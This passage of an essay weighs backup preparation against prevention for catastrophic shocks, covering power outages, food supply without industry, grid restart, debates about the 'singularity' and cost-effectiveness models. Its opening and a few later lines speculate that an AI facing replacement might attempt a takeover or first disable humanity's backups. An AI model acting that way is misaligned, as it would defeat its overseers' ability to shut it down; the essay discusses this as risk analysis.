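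Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience would deter an AI from attempting a takeover. If people could shut down its infrastructure and survive, their threat to do so would be credible, and the AI would be less sure of success. This could work only on a system that plans ahead, knows about the preparations and has something to lose, so it could not prevent accidents. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might gamble anyway. A patient one might wait until it could disable the backup first. No experiment supports the claim so far, so deterrence is at best a possible added benefit of preparing.

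Backup is useful even if the argument about shutdowns is wrong, because a town without electricity needs the same water pumps and food whether its own government or a foreign hacker caused the blackout.

### What two short outages showed

On 19 July 2024 the computer-security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time, often in person. Encrypted machines also needed recovery keys, which some organisations had stored on servers that had crashed too.

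During the CrowdStrike outage, services that could switch to paper continued slowly. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, and doctors' surgeries in England went back to paper notes. The fault lasted little more than an hour, but recovery took days. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its software for assigning crews could not catch up with the backlog.

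The blackout of 28 April 2025 hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Rising voltage had caused generators to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. Trains stopped, card payments failed, and mobile service faded as the batteries at phone masts ran down. Hospitals ran on diesel generators and postponed routine work, while people paid in cash and followed the news on battery radios. A family of three in Galicia died of suspected carbon monoxide poisoning from a home generator.

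Operators restarted the grid using power stations that can start without outside electricity, and Spain also drew power from France and Morocco. The main transmission network was back after about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

In both cases, manual methods and spare capacity kept the most urgent services going, but they were needed for only hours or days. Generators had enough fuel or could get more, shops still had food, and staff knew the emergency would end soon. Very little equipment was damaged, and help was available from places where everything still worked. In a shutdown lasting months, none of this would be certain. If the shutdown was meant to contain an AI, people might also be unable to remove the cause of the shutdown, whereas CrowdStrike could withdraw its update.

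Backup equipment also wears out. During Venezuela's long series of blackouts in 2019, one small supermarket's generator broke down twice in three weeks, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019). If 5 per cent of a country's working generators failed each week and nobody could repair them, 95 per cent would still work after one week, so a weekend test would find almost nothing wrong, but only 54 per cent would work after twelve weeks and 26 per cent after half a year.

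Many services cannot recover until power returns. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) reports an analysis in which the return of electricity accounted for 89 per cent of the recovery of water systems, 93 per cent for telecommunications and 77 per cent for hospitals. Supply chains add to the problem because many firms hold little stock and rely on frequent long-distance deliveries. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* describes a forecast that a long blackout would set off panic buying of petrol, bottled water and non-perishable food. Shops could therefore run out much sooner than normal sales would suggest.

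### Food without industry

Researchers who study longer failures use the term "global catastrophic infrastructure loss". *No Place to Hide?* defines it as the disruption of infrastructure and industry across at least a continent, and gives a prolonged blackout as the most likely cause. No such disaster has happened, so the evidence comes from models.

How long the power stays off matters most. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how food supplies depend on the electric grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and checks the model against the Venezuelan blackouts. In its simulation of a cyberattack that severely damages the US grid but allows recovery within weeks or months, food consumption falls substantially, though there is probably still enough food for everyone if people share it fairly.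 If an electromagnetic pulse disables most of the mainland grid and recovery takes a year, famine becomes possible.

A deliberate shutdown would probably be closer to the cyberattack case, because it would not have to destroy equipment. But it could last much longer if people had to replace computers and network equipment before they felt safe reconnecting anything.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, examined what would happen to farming if electricity failed worldwide. They used data on today's farms to estimate how harvests depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then estimated harvests with these inputs reduced or removed. In the first year of their scenario, farmers still have fuel for their machines because stored diesel is about 1.3 times agriculture's annual use. They have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser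 and pesticide, and no irrigation from powered pumps. After that year, all the stocks are gone and animals have to pull the ploughs.

| Crop | Fall in harvest in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Maize | 30 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Rice | 32 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Soya beans | 15 per cent | 42 per cent |

In the model, Africa loses least, about a quarter of its harvest, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs. Parts of central Europe lose up to three quarters. Actual losses could be larger, because the model leaves out problems such as seed shortages and farmers who have never worked without machines. It also produces at least one implausible result, possibly because of mismatched data: rice grows better without pesticides. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

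Trade would spread the losses to countries that import their food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the crop losses for the years after stocks run out and assumes that each country's exports fall in proportion to its harvest. If a country buys 60 per cent of its wheat from a supplier whose harvest halves, and the rest from one whose harvest falls by a quarter, its wheat imports fall by 40 per cent. Across the four crops, most countries lose between 25 and 50 per cent of their imports.

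Jehn and colleagues treat this as a minimum because they assumed that ships and lorries keep running, which is doubtful once fuel production stops, and that no government bans exports to protect its own people. Losing a few major exporters would do disproportionate damage. When the team removed the most active exporters from the network one after another, trade collapsed after 10 to 20 per cent of them were gone.

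In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion despite a harsher assumption, that harvests would fall by 60 per cent, to roughly pre-industrial levels. If people then stopped using edible crops for animal feed and biofuel, halved food waste, and planted more beans and peas to fertilise the soil, farms could still supply 115 per cent of the food humanity needs. The world also has about four months of food in storage, but both the food produced and the stores are very unevenly distributed.

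| Region | Food in storage | Daily food per person without industry |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 9.7 months | 5,500 kilocalories |
| South America | 5.0 months | 3,300 kilocalories |
| Europe | 6.9 months | 1,300 kilocalories |
| Asia | 3.4 months | 2,200 kilocalories |
| Oceania | 13.2 months | 7,400 kilocalories |
| Africa | 1.7 months | 1,800 kilocalories |
| World | 4.1 months | 2,400 kilocalories |

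An adult needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day or a little more, so Europe would have far too little food while North America would have more than twice what it needed. Cole and colleagues calculate that 440 million people, 280 million of them from Europe, could move to where the food is, on wind-powered ships if necessary. They think other food sources would probably make this unnecessary. They leave out economics and politics, which would largely decide whether North America accepted the newcomers or sent grain to Europe instead. Their study shows that famine is not physically inevitable, but it provides little evidence about whether people would avoid one.

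Timing is another difficulty. Farmers cannot harvest a new crop of beans the week after the power fails, so stored food has to fill the gap. If stores would last *S* months on their own, and farms and trade still supply a fraction *f* of what people need, the stores last

*S* ÷ (1 − *f*) months.

Four months of food lasts eight months if half of what people normally need still arrives, and twenty months if four fifths does. Keeping some deliveries running may therefore help as much as a much larger stockpile.

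Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled*, considered an even worse case, in which a nuclear war also blocks much of the sunlight. They suggest pressing edible protein from leaves and growing mushrooms on dead trees, and conclude that everyone could eat with minimal advance preparation. But they say their calculations are accurate only to within a factor of ten, so there could easily be too little food.

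Some backup foods would be of little use in a general power shutdown. For example, *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States could produce food on a large scale by feeding natural gas to edible bacteria. That might save the country if its crops failed, but only if its factories still worked.

David Denkenberger co-wrote all the studies of food without industry described here, and several of his colleagues worked on more than one. Many work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that promotes this kind of preparation. Readers can inspect the studies' models and assumptions, but the studies do not independently confirm each other.

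### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a complete blackout, operators begin with a station that can start itself, such as a hydroelectric plant with batteries or a small diesel generator. This station sends power along a line to a larger one, which can then start. Operators have to connect customers in small groups, because supply and demand must stay almost equal and a large mismatch can black out the system again. Finally, they join the separate areas.

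The Iberian recovery shows that a grid can be restarted within a day when the equipment is intact and the neighbours have power. If several countries' grids shut down together, each country would need enough power stations of its own that can start without outside electricity. Operators would also need radios or telephones that work without the public network. Otherwise, a government that had switched off that network to contain an AI might be unable to restore power.

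Security measures could slow the restart. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power stations restart only after two people authorise it in person. This would make it harder for an AI to switch the power back on, but restoring power would then depend on those people reaching their workplace, perhaps without fuel or phones.

Damaged equipment is the greatest obstacle. Manufacturers often build large transformers to order, and Moersdorf and colleagues put the wait at 12 to 24 months. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at one Californian substation, and *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* reports that repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. A country that lost hundreds at once would wait far longer unless it had spares. Standard designs that fit many substations would let a small reserve cover more losses.

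Until the grid returns, local generators could power water pumps, hospitals and cold stores for medicine. Diesel runs out, so a study listed in *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* examined whether people could modify ordinary cars to generate electricity from wood gas, which is made by heating wood with little air. Wood gas could power a few critical services where wood is plentiful, but not a city.

### Manual controls, stocks, records and skills

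Manual controls let people run equipment when they cannot trust its computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three electricity companies. The companies sent crews to the substations to work the switches by hand, and restored supply within about six hours. A company running a newer network with no manual switches, or with too few staff to operate them, could not have done the same. Operators who install automation should keep the manual controls and enough people who know how to use them.

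Food reserves are the most straightforward measure, but they are expensive. According to Moersdorf and colleagues, who use a somewhat higher estimate than Cole and colleagues, the world's reserves would last four to seven months, and buying much more could raise prices for people who already struggle to afford food. Starting in places with low stocks and high imports would be cheaper. In an emergency, people could also eat grain meant for livestock. Governments could agree in advance not to ban exports and plan how to ration food, since the hopeful results of Blouin and colleagues depend on fair distribution.

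Medicines need the same preparation as food, but researchers have studied them less. Some are harder to store. Insulin, for instance, has to stay cool, so a large reserve depends on power for refrigeration. Other needs may be easier to meet. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concludes that nearly everyone could have water, sanitation, shelter and basic health care in the short and medium term, even without industry.

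Offline records cost very little. A hospital can print a list of its patients and their prescriptions every night, and a water company can keep paper maps of its pipes and valves. Copies of recovery keys and restart instructions belong in a safe as well as on the computers they are meant to restore. Instructions for growing food without industry also have to reach people beforehand because, as Cole and colleagues point out, nobody could send them out once communications had failed.

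Skills take longest to replace, because a country cannot train thousands of grid engineers or farmers in a few months. Some small farmers still use traditional methods, and Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that they could teach others. Vinge wanted hobbyists to play a similar role in electronics.

People may also find it harder to keep working as an emergency goes on. *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk* (Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues, 2026) argues that most disaster psychology assumes stable institutions and a quick return to normal life. Nurses who stay on duty for two days after a blackout may not manage two months, especially if their families are hungry. A realistic plan would need replacement staff and food for workers' families as well as fuel for the generators.

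Governments have done little to prepare such backups. Gruetzemacher describes resilience as politically easier than slowing AI down, but says that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. It is unclear whether US emergency plans would work if infrastructure failed across the whole country. Exercises could begin to answer that question. A city could run its water system by hand for a day, or a hospital could use only paper records for a weekend. Testing generators for several weeks would cost more, but would reveal faults that don't appear in a weekend test.

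## Can anyone prepare for a shock that cannot be described?

Some critics of the fallback argument say that nobody has described a singularity shock well enough to rehearse for one in the way a hospital can rehearse for a power cut. They complain that writers use "singularity" for several different events, one of them supposedly unimaginable, and that many of the claims are too vague for any evidence to count against them.

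### Nine meanings of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. Some concern the pace of technology, and in one of these progress becomes infinite, which hardly anyone thinks plausible. Others concern the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours, or a shift to a new form of social organisation. Vinge's 1993 essay combines several meanings. The table compares five with very different implications.

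| Meaning | What it predicts | What follows for a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Society has less and less time to build each new defence |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems build more intelligent ones in a strong feedback loop | Build before the loop starts, if it is likely to do harm |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what happens after a certain point | Nothing in particular |
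| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection makes society unstable and ends in a crisis | Keep simple systems that work when complex ones fail |
| Inflexion point | Progress peaks and then slows down | The need may be greatest around the peak |

Only the complexity disaster includes a crisis in its definition. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which growth uses up resources and leads to collapse unless somebody finds a major innovation in time. Each innovation allows more growth, but the next crisis comes sooner. The time between crises is proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1), where *N* is the city's size and β measures how strongly wealth and invention increase with size. If β were 1.2, a city that had grown tenfold would have about 63 per cent as long to find its next innovation.

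The models also give different dates. One that Sandberg cites puts the inflexion point of physics in 1925, which means its singularity has already passed. Another fits a formula to five turning points in human thought, which converge on 2053. A third doesn't require progress to accelerate. If AI gained one point a year on a scale where all humans score between 100 and 103, it would seem unimpressive for a century and then overtake everyone within three years.

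The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorts ideas about the singularity into three schools, which are accelerating change, the event horizon (Sandberg's prediction horizon) and the intelligence explosion. The schools support each other in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. For example, anyone who uses the historical trend in computing to predict the year 2099 is assuming that a superhuman mind will neither speed up the trend nor make prediction impossible. A writer who takes the speed of change from one school and its unpredictability from another may therefore describe an event that no single school predicts.

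This part of the objection is weaker than it was. In 2009 Sandberg noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and researchers have since produced several. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates explosions driven by software alone from those that also need better chip designs or automated chip factories, which take longer to build. But these models describe the acceleration much better than the harm, so a planner who knew the exact returns to research effort would still not know whether to buy grain or spare electrical transformers.

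### Unimaginable events

If events after the singularity are literally as far beyond human understanding as opera is beyond a flatworm's, as Vinge suggested, there is no reason to choose any particular preparation. A grain store helps only if people still need to eat and can reach the grain. Someone who knows nothing about the future has no reason to expect the store to do more good than harm. The same ignorance would undermine the case for preventing the singularity, because nobody could say that avoiding it would be better.

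The claim that we can predict nothing about a superintelligence is hard to defend. Yudkowsky gives the usual argument for it, that predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict that Deep Blue will beat a beginner. This kind of prediction is little help to anyone building a bunker, because it suggests that people hiding from a hostile superintelligence would lose, but not how they could do better.

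Forecasts usually become less reliable gradually as they look further ahead. Sandberg describes an economic model in which small errors about a market's current state can grow exponentially. If the error doubles every month, measuring the market ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only a little over three months. Weather forecasts have a similar limit. No one can say in October whether it will snow on 20 January, but officials in a northern town still buy road salt because they know what snow does to roads.

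Some facts about people are just as dependable. They will need water and food as long as they have human bodies, whatever AI systems are doing. A shock could also come well before the prediction horizon, since criminals could black out a country using AI that is not superhuman. Vinge's point therefore counts most against preparing for a superintelligence, where Beckstead's overkill objection is already strong.

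### Claims that fit every outcome

In his talk *The Singularity* (2004), the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling made an early version of the complaint about untestable claims. He said that the argument depended on a "magic term", intelligence, and that without definitions "it is very easy to divide by zero" and reach infinite speed. He called the singularity an end-of-history notion that was already dated. He said that the world was still intelligible with 2005 approaching, and that water networks had not accelerated wildly as computer networks had.

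The point about definitions is sound, but an infinity in a model does not refute the model. Sandberg notes that theories of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take to mark where the theory stops applying. Vinge had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast can fail because it has a deadline, but the fact that the world was still intelligible in 2004 was only weak evidence against it.

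Sterling returned to the subject in 2013, when Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers a question each year, asked what people should worry about. He replied that a singularity had no business model and that no major power group wanted to provoke one. Those claims were specific enough to check, and they now look wrong. Leading AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and customers pay for the resulting models. By 2023, according to a reader's summary in *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023*, Sterling expected a hangover after the excitement. As summarised, that forecast has no date, so it is as hard to refute as the claims he criticised.

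The complaint has since spread to AI risk in general. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people worried about AI have no standard argument to answer. They say the closest is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but that it lacks the evidence its title calls for. They have an interest in the matter, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. But the fallback argument is even more exposed to this complaint, because no book sets it out.

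A warning that AI may cause a sudden catastrophe is hard to check, though not meaningless. If someone gives this warning in 2026 and nothing has happened by 2036, they can say that the catastrophe is still to come or that precautions prevented it. Someone who warns that a house may burn down can say the same, but insurers can estimate that risk from records of many house fires. No such records exist for AI takeoffs.

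Testing the premises separately avoids the problem. If AI took over most research and progress still slowed, that would count against the first premise, and people could observe it before any catastrophe.

### Safety without a forecast

One reply to the whole objection is that good preparation does not require a description of the shock. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, applies this idea to "black swan" extinction events, catastrophes so far outside normal expectations that nobody has listed them. Engineers face a smaller version of the problem, because complex machines fail in ways their designers did not foresee.

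Engineers often prepare for dangers they cannot describe in advance by leaving a margin. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tonnes, they might limit the traffic to 50 or even 10. The margin helps whether the danger turns out to be rust, bad steel or a mistake in the calculations. Engineers also add barriers. A ship's designers divide the hull with watertight walls, so that a hole floods one compartment and leaves the rest dry. The walls work whether the ship has hit a rock, a mine or another ship. The ship also carries lifeboats in case the walls fail.

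Jebari says each barrier should be enough on its own, one barrier's failure should not cause the next to fail, and the barriers should be as different from each other as possible. Suppose a system has three barriers and each fails in one shock out of ten. If they fail independently, all three fail in one shock out of a thousand. But if one shock in fifty disables all three, the system fails at least twenty times as often.

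Barriers also depend on assumptions about the size of the damage. The *Titanic* could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened more than four, and water spilled over the tops of the walls into the compartments behind. To prevent this, the designers had to allow for a hole that long, whether or not they foresaw an iceberg.

Jebari proposes underground refuges as an extra barrier for humanity, with about 150 people always inside and a new group moving in every year or so. Even this design depends on describing particular catastrophes. Jebari wants the refuges far from cities because a nuclear war would target cities, and wants newcomers quarantined to keep out disease. The doors might lock automatically after a signal such as a crash in world share prices, to stop residents from leaving too soon. A hostile AI might be able to cause or prevent such a crash.

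In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim identifies a similar weakness in engineering generally. Fault-tolerant systems are designed to handle the faults engineers expect. Engineers also try to meet reliability targets with as few backups as possible, which leaves little spare capacity for unexpected faults. Manheim still considers resilience useful when nobody can identify or measure the risk.

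One of Manheim's examples shows how people can prepare for a shock they cannot describe. A dairy farm that keeps its feed records on a remote server may be unable to feed its cows if the server disappears. A printed copy of the records would solve that problem whether the cause was a hacker, a bankrupt supplier or something nobody has thought of. If the farm depends on 20 separate things and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one fails. If the farm learns to do without one of them, that one no longer adds to the risk, whatever might have made it fail. People preparing a backup therefore need to know what might stop working, and for how long, more than they need to know why.

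### Are known catastrophes a fair sample?

In reply to Jebari, Beckstead conceded that nobody could prove that refuges would be useless in a wholly unforeseen catastrophe. But he thought they would do little good in the known ones, and his default assumption was that the same would be true of unknown ones. He thought the same reasons would apply, since an unforeseen catastrophe would probably also be too severe for refuges to help or too mild to require them, or would do its damage through famine or social collapse.

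Even an unprecedented event must fall between overkill and underkill for a refuge to decide humanity's fate, so this part of the argument does not depend on the sample. The sample does matter for estimating how often such events would fall in that range.

Beckstead's list is a small sample of fourteen kinds of catastrophe, leaving aside earthquakes and hurricanes. Two of them, engineered pandemics and cobalt bombs, might leave survivors only in a refuge, and he doubted even those. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be of a given kind by adding one to the number of such cases so far and two to the total number of cases. It puts the chance that the next kind of catastrophe would leave survivors only in a refuge at 3/16, or 19 per cent, if both cases count, and 1/16, or about 6 per cent, if neither does. So even an unbiased list of this length could not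 show that the chance is close to zero.

The list is probably not representative. It contains what a few authors had thought of by 2014, and people who write about the end of the world tend to focus on complete destruction. They may have overlooked less dramatic catastrophes that kill most people but not everyone, which would favour Jebari's view.

But with AI, the bias could also run in the opposite direction. An intelligent opponent looks for ways round a barrier, unlike a flood or metal fatigue. Jebari's own examples of layered barriers include a medieval fortress with a moat, high walls and boiling oil. Fortresses held off many armies until attackers acquired heavy cannon, which could break the walls from a distance. An AI far more capable than its designers expected might make safety barriers obsolete in the same way.

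Jebari is right that people can prepare for causes they have not foreseen, but Beckstead gives good reason to doubt that a sealed refuge is the best way. They disagree less about other kinds of backup. Jebari calls scattered food stockpiles promising because they are fairly cheap and would probably help in many disasters. Beckstead suspected that adding to the general stock of skills, equipment and food would help recovery more than refuges would.

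### A standard for a well-specified shock

A claim about a singularity shock is specific enough to plan for if it states the cause, the speed, which systems would be lost and for how long, who would survive, which backup would help, and what observation would count against the claim. The table applies this standard to a vague statement and a precise one. The vague statement comes from *Technological Singularity*, a version of Vinge's 1993 essay, which predicts that "all the human rules" will cease to apply, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". The precise statement is invented, and its figures are not a forecast.

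| | Vinge's statement | A precise claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Machines that simulate the world much faster than people can | Attackers use AI to take over the control systems of most of a country's power companies by 2030 |
| Speed | Perhaps the blink of an eye | One night, after less than a week's warning |
| Systems lost | "All the human rules" | Electricity, then pumped water, card payments and phones |
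| Duration | Not stated | Eight to twelve weeks |
| Survivors | Not stated | Nearly everyone at first, then fewer as water and medicine run short |
| Useful backup | None follows | Manual controls, generators for water pumps, stored food and medicine, paper records |
| Evidence against it | No superhuman intelligence by 2030, though this would refute only the timetable | Realistic exercises in which AI attacks the controls and staff restore power by hand within two days |

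Failing this test does not make Vinge's statement false, because he was describing a historical change, not writing an emergency plan. But nobody can use the statement on its own to justify buying anything. A water company could use the precise claim to work out how much fuel to store, although that claim may well be wrong.

Mistakes are easier to find in precise claims. The claim about the cobalt bomb, for example, involves a specific material that would have to spread over the whole Earth, so Beckstead could check it against a failed British experiment with cobalt in a bomb and a sceptical analysis from 1950.

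Jebari says that the contamination would stay lethal for about 60 years, but suggests powering the refuge with a reactor that runs for 30 years without refuelling. On these figures, the residents would run out of power halfway through their stay unless they had more fuel or a second reactor. Radioactive cobalt loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so after 30 years the radiation would have fallen to about a fiftieth of its original level, compared with about a 2,700th after 60.

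A claim about a future shock can justify some preparation even if it leaves out the cause. But without a cause, it gives no reason to think that faster AI progress makes the shock more likely, so it could justify a fallback, but not as a response to the singularity.

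## Is a fallback worth its cost compared with prevention?

Money spent on grain stores or backup radios cannot also pay for work that makes a shock less likely. Choosing between these uses requires a common measure of value, but there are two usual measures, and the same project can look worthwhile by one and not by the other.

### Lives saved or futures saved

The simpler measure is cost per life saved. As an invented example, suppose a refuge for 200 people costs $100 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of saving them. It would save two lives on average, at $50 million each. Good global health programmes save a life for a few thousand dollars, so the refuge is very poor value on this measure.

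The other measure is the cost of reducing the risk of permanent collapse by a given amount, where permanent collapse means that humanity dies out or never recovers. Suppose the same refuge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning extinction into recovery. If a trillion people would live in the future if humanity survives, the refuge saves 100 million lives on average, at $1 each. This is what Beckstead means by a low "cost per future generation allowed to exist".

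The second result depends almost entirely on how much we value future people. Economists usually discount later benefits, and at 3 per cent a year a life 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth of a life today. Many philosophers reply that a person's birth date does not affect how much their life matters. Prevention also protects future people, so valuing them is a reason to spend more on both prevention and fallbacks, and does not by itself favour either.

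### A model of food and AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison. Resilient foods can be produced with little sunlight, such as mushrooms or seaweed. Funding for them would pay for research, planning and pilot projects, not stockpiles. The main danger in the paper's model is a nuclear war whose smoke blocks the sun, so the model compares preparing for one kind of disaster with preventing another.

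One half of the model estimates how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar spent on food would preserve, and the other half does the same for AI safety research. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times. The model has two versions, one based partly on a survey of catastrophe researchers and the other on the judgement of Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper. The table gives each version's average inputs for food.

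| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | $80 million | $40 million |
| Time the preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10 per cent fall in food production | 3 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
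| Long-term potential lost in such a fall | 13 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

In Sandberg's version nearly all the benefit comes from nuclear war. Multiplying the averages gives

0.5% × 75 × 7% × 20% ≈ 0.5%

of humanity's potential for $40 million, or about 0.013 per cent per million dollars.

For AI, both versions assume an average loss of roughly 5 per cent of humanity's potential. They also assume that there are about 500 safety researchers, each costing $6 million over a career, and that doubling their number would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. They assume the first extra researcher would do 1.4 times as much good as the average one and bring in others, multiplying the effect by a further 2.3. On these assumptions, each million dollars saves about 0.00016 per cent of humanity's potential.

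On these averages, food is about 80 times as cost-effective as safety research, but the full simulation gives a ratio of only 10. This is probably because safety researchers are very scarce in some runs, which makes each extra one extremely valuable. The next table gives the simulation's results, with the estimated probability that food is more cost-effective in brackets.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
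|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 times as good (98 per cent) | 100 times (99 per cent) |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times (92 per cent) | 10 times (97 per cent) |
| The last dollar of the programme | 6 times (84 per cent) | 3 to 4 times (93 per cent) |

The next dollar is so cost-effective because the model assumes that each extra dollar is worth less in proportion to what people have already spent on this work, which was under $1 million by 2022.

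The survey version is most sensitive to the long-term damage from a 10 per cent fall in food production. The two versions' estimates of that damage differ by a factor of more than 400. Sandberg's version is most sensitive to the chance of nuclear war. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when Denkenberger and colleagues set three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at the same time.

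However, the ranges themselves rest on very little evidence. Only 8 of the 32 researchers surveyed replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had links to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes resilient foods. Their average of 42 per cent for the damage from nuclear war also looks high compared with an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. *Civilisation resilience*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Rodriguez thinks humanity would be 90 to 97 per cent likely to recover even if 90 to 99.99 per cent of people died. This leaves a loss of 3 to 10 per cent, close to Sandberg's figure. A war could still do permanent damage in other ways, for instance by leading to a lasting worldwide dictatorship.

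Other experts criticised the model when they evaluated *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal. One of the three evaluators objected that the paper never compares resilient foods with doing nothing, so a mediocre case for them could look excellent next to a very poor case for AI safety. The same evaluator criticised the lack of discounting and thought it absurd on its face that spending $86 million could prevent about 40 per cent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war.

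The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They also said they had meant only to show that resilient foods deserved more money, never to divert it from AI safety. In answer to the first objection, they calculated that their programme was about 10,000 times as cost-effective as a benchmark from Open Philanthropy. An advantage that large is a reason to doubt the inputs, because few opportunities that good go unfunded for long.

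### The closest case to an AI shock

A related paper by the same team, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, is more relevant to AI. It covers solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks, and mentions that people might cut off the power themselves to stop a rogue AI. Its plan would cost $30 million to $50 million. About $5 million of that would buy a shortwave radio network with its own power supply and 4,000 receivers. This would put 80 per cent of the world's population within a day's journey of instructions for living without industry. The rest would pay for writing and testing the instructions and for government planning. By comparison, protecting the US grid alone against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion.

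This paper also has two versions, and their estimates differ much more. Averaged over the whole programme, the plan is 100 times as good as AI safety research in the version based partly on a poll of conference participants, but only a fifth as good in Sandberg's. The main reason is that the poll implies the plan would prevent 40 per cent of the long-term damage from a worldwide loss of industry, while Sandberg put the figure at 3 per cent. Sandberg thought instructions might never reach the people who needed them. A trial could cheaply narrow this gap by giving untrained people the instructions and seeing whether they could follow them.

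In both versions, the next dollar is better spent on the plan, by a factor of 20 in Sandberg's and 5,000 in the other. The first steps, such as giving printed instructions to governments and to people with protected radios, cost very little. Both versions therefore support taking these steps, but their results differ on the full programme.

### What has changed since 2022

The 2022 paper put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, and expected $3 billion in total. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* now announces up to $10 million, as much as that yearly figure, for research into the risks of many AI agents interacting. If others have already paid for the most valuable safety work, an extra dollar there does less good, which favours spending on food.

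Shorter forecasts for advanced AI favour AI safety over food preparation. The model assumes that food preparation would lose its value once AI can do everything people can, because the AI would either destroy humanity or supply much better technology. Sandberg's version counts 75 years of benefit, but polled AI experts and laboratory leaders now expect advanced AI well before those 75 years end.

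The table starts from the average ratio of 10 in Sandberg's version and changes one or more inputs, assuming that each simply scales the result. The changes are illustrations, not new estimates.

| Change | Food compared with AI safety |
|---|---|
| None | 10 times as good |
| Preparation stays useful for 15 years | 2 times |
| AI risk is twice as high | 5 times |
| Preparation costs twice as much | 5 times |
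| All three of these | Half as good |
| AI safety has already received $6 billion | 20 times |
| AI doubles the yearly chance of nuclear war | 20 times |
| All five | 2 times |

The changes since 2022 therefore weaken, but do not reverse, the claim that food is clearly the better use of money. The last single change also points to a gap in the model, which treats AI and nuclear war as independent. In the model, AI either kills everyone or solves the problem, which leaves out the AI shocks that a fallback is for, those that people could survive with help. Including them would raise the value of preparing, but nobody has estimated by how much.

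### Shelters compared with other kinds of protection

The case for shelters is weaker than the case for food. In Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014), staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell endorsed an investigation they had paid Beckstead to do. They found his doubts about refuges persuasive and thought there were better ways to deal even with engineered pandemics, the most likely exception.

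Beckstead guessed that measures against pandemics in general would reduce the risk of extinction more than refuges would, and they would also prevent milder outbreaks, which are far more likely. For recovery, he expected more from resilient industry and farming than from training a small group to rebuild civilisation. He made these conjectures after 32 hours of work, without a cost model. But they support backups that maintain water and food supplies, so his investigation is evidence against bunkers, not against fallbacks in general.

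80,000 Hours takes a similar view of the whole field, recommending work on civilisation's resilience only "sometimes" because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities. It does note, though, that such work gets very little attention.

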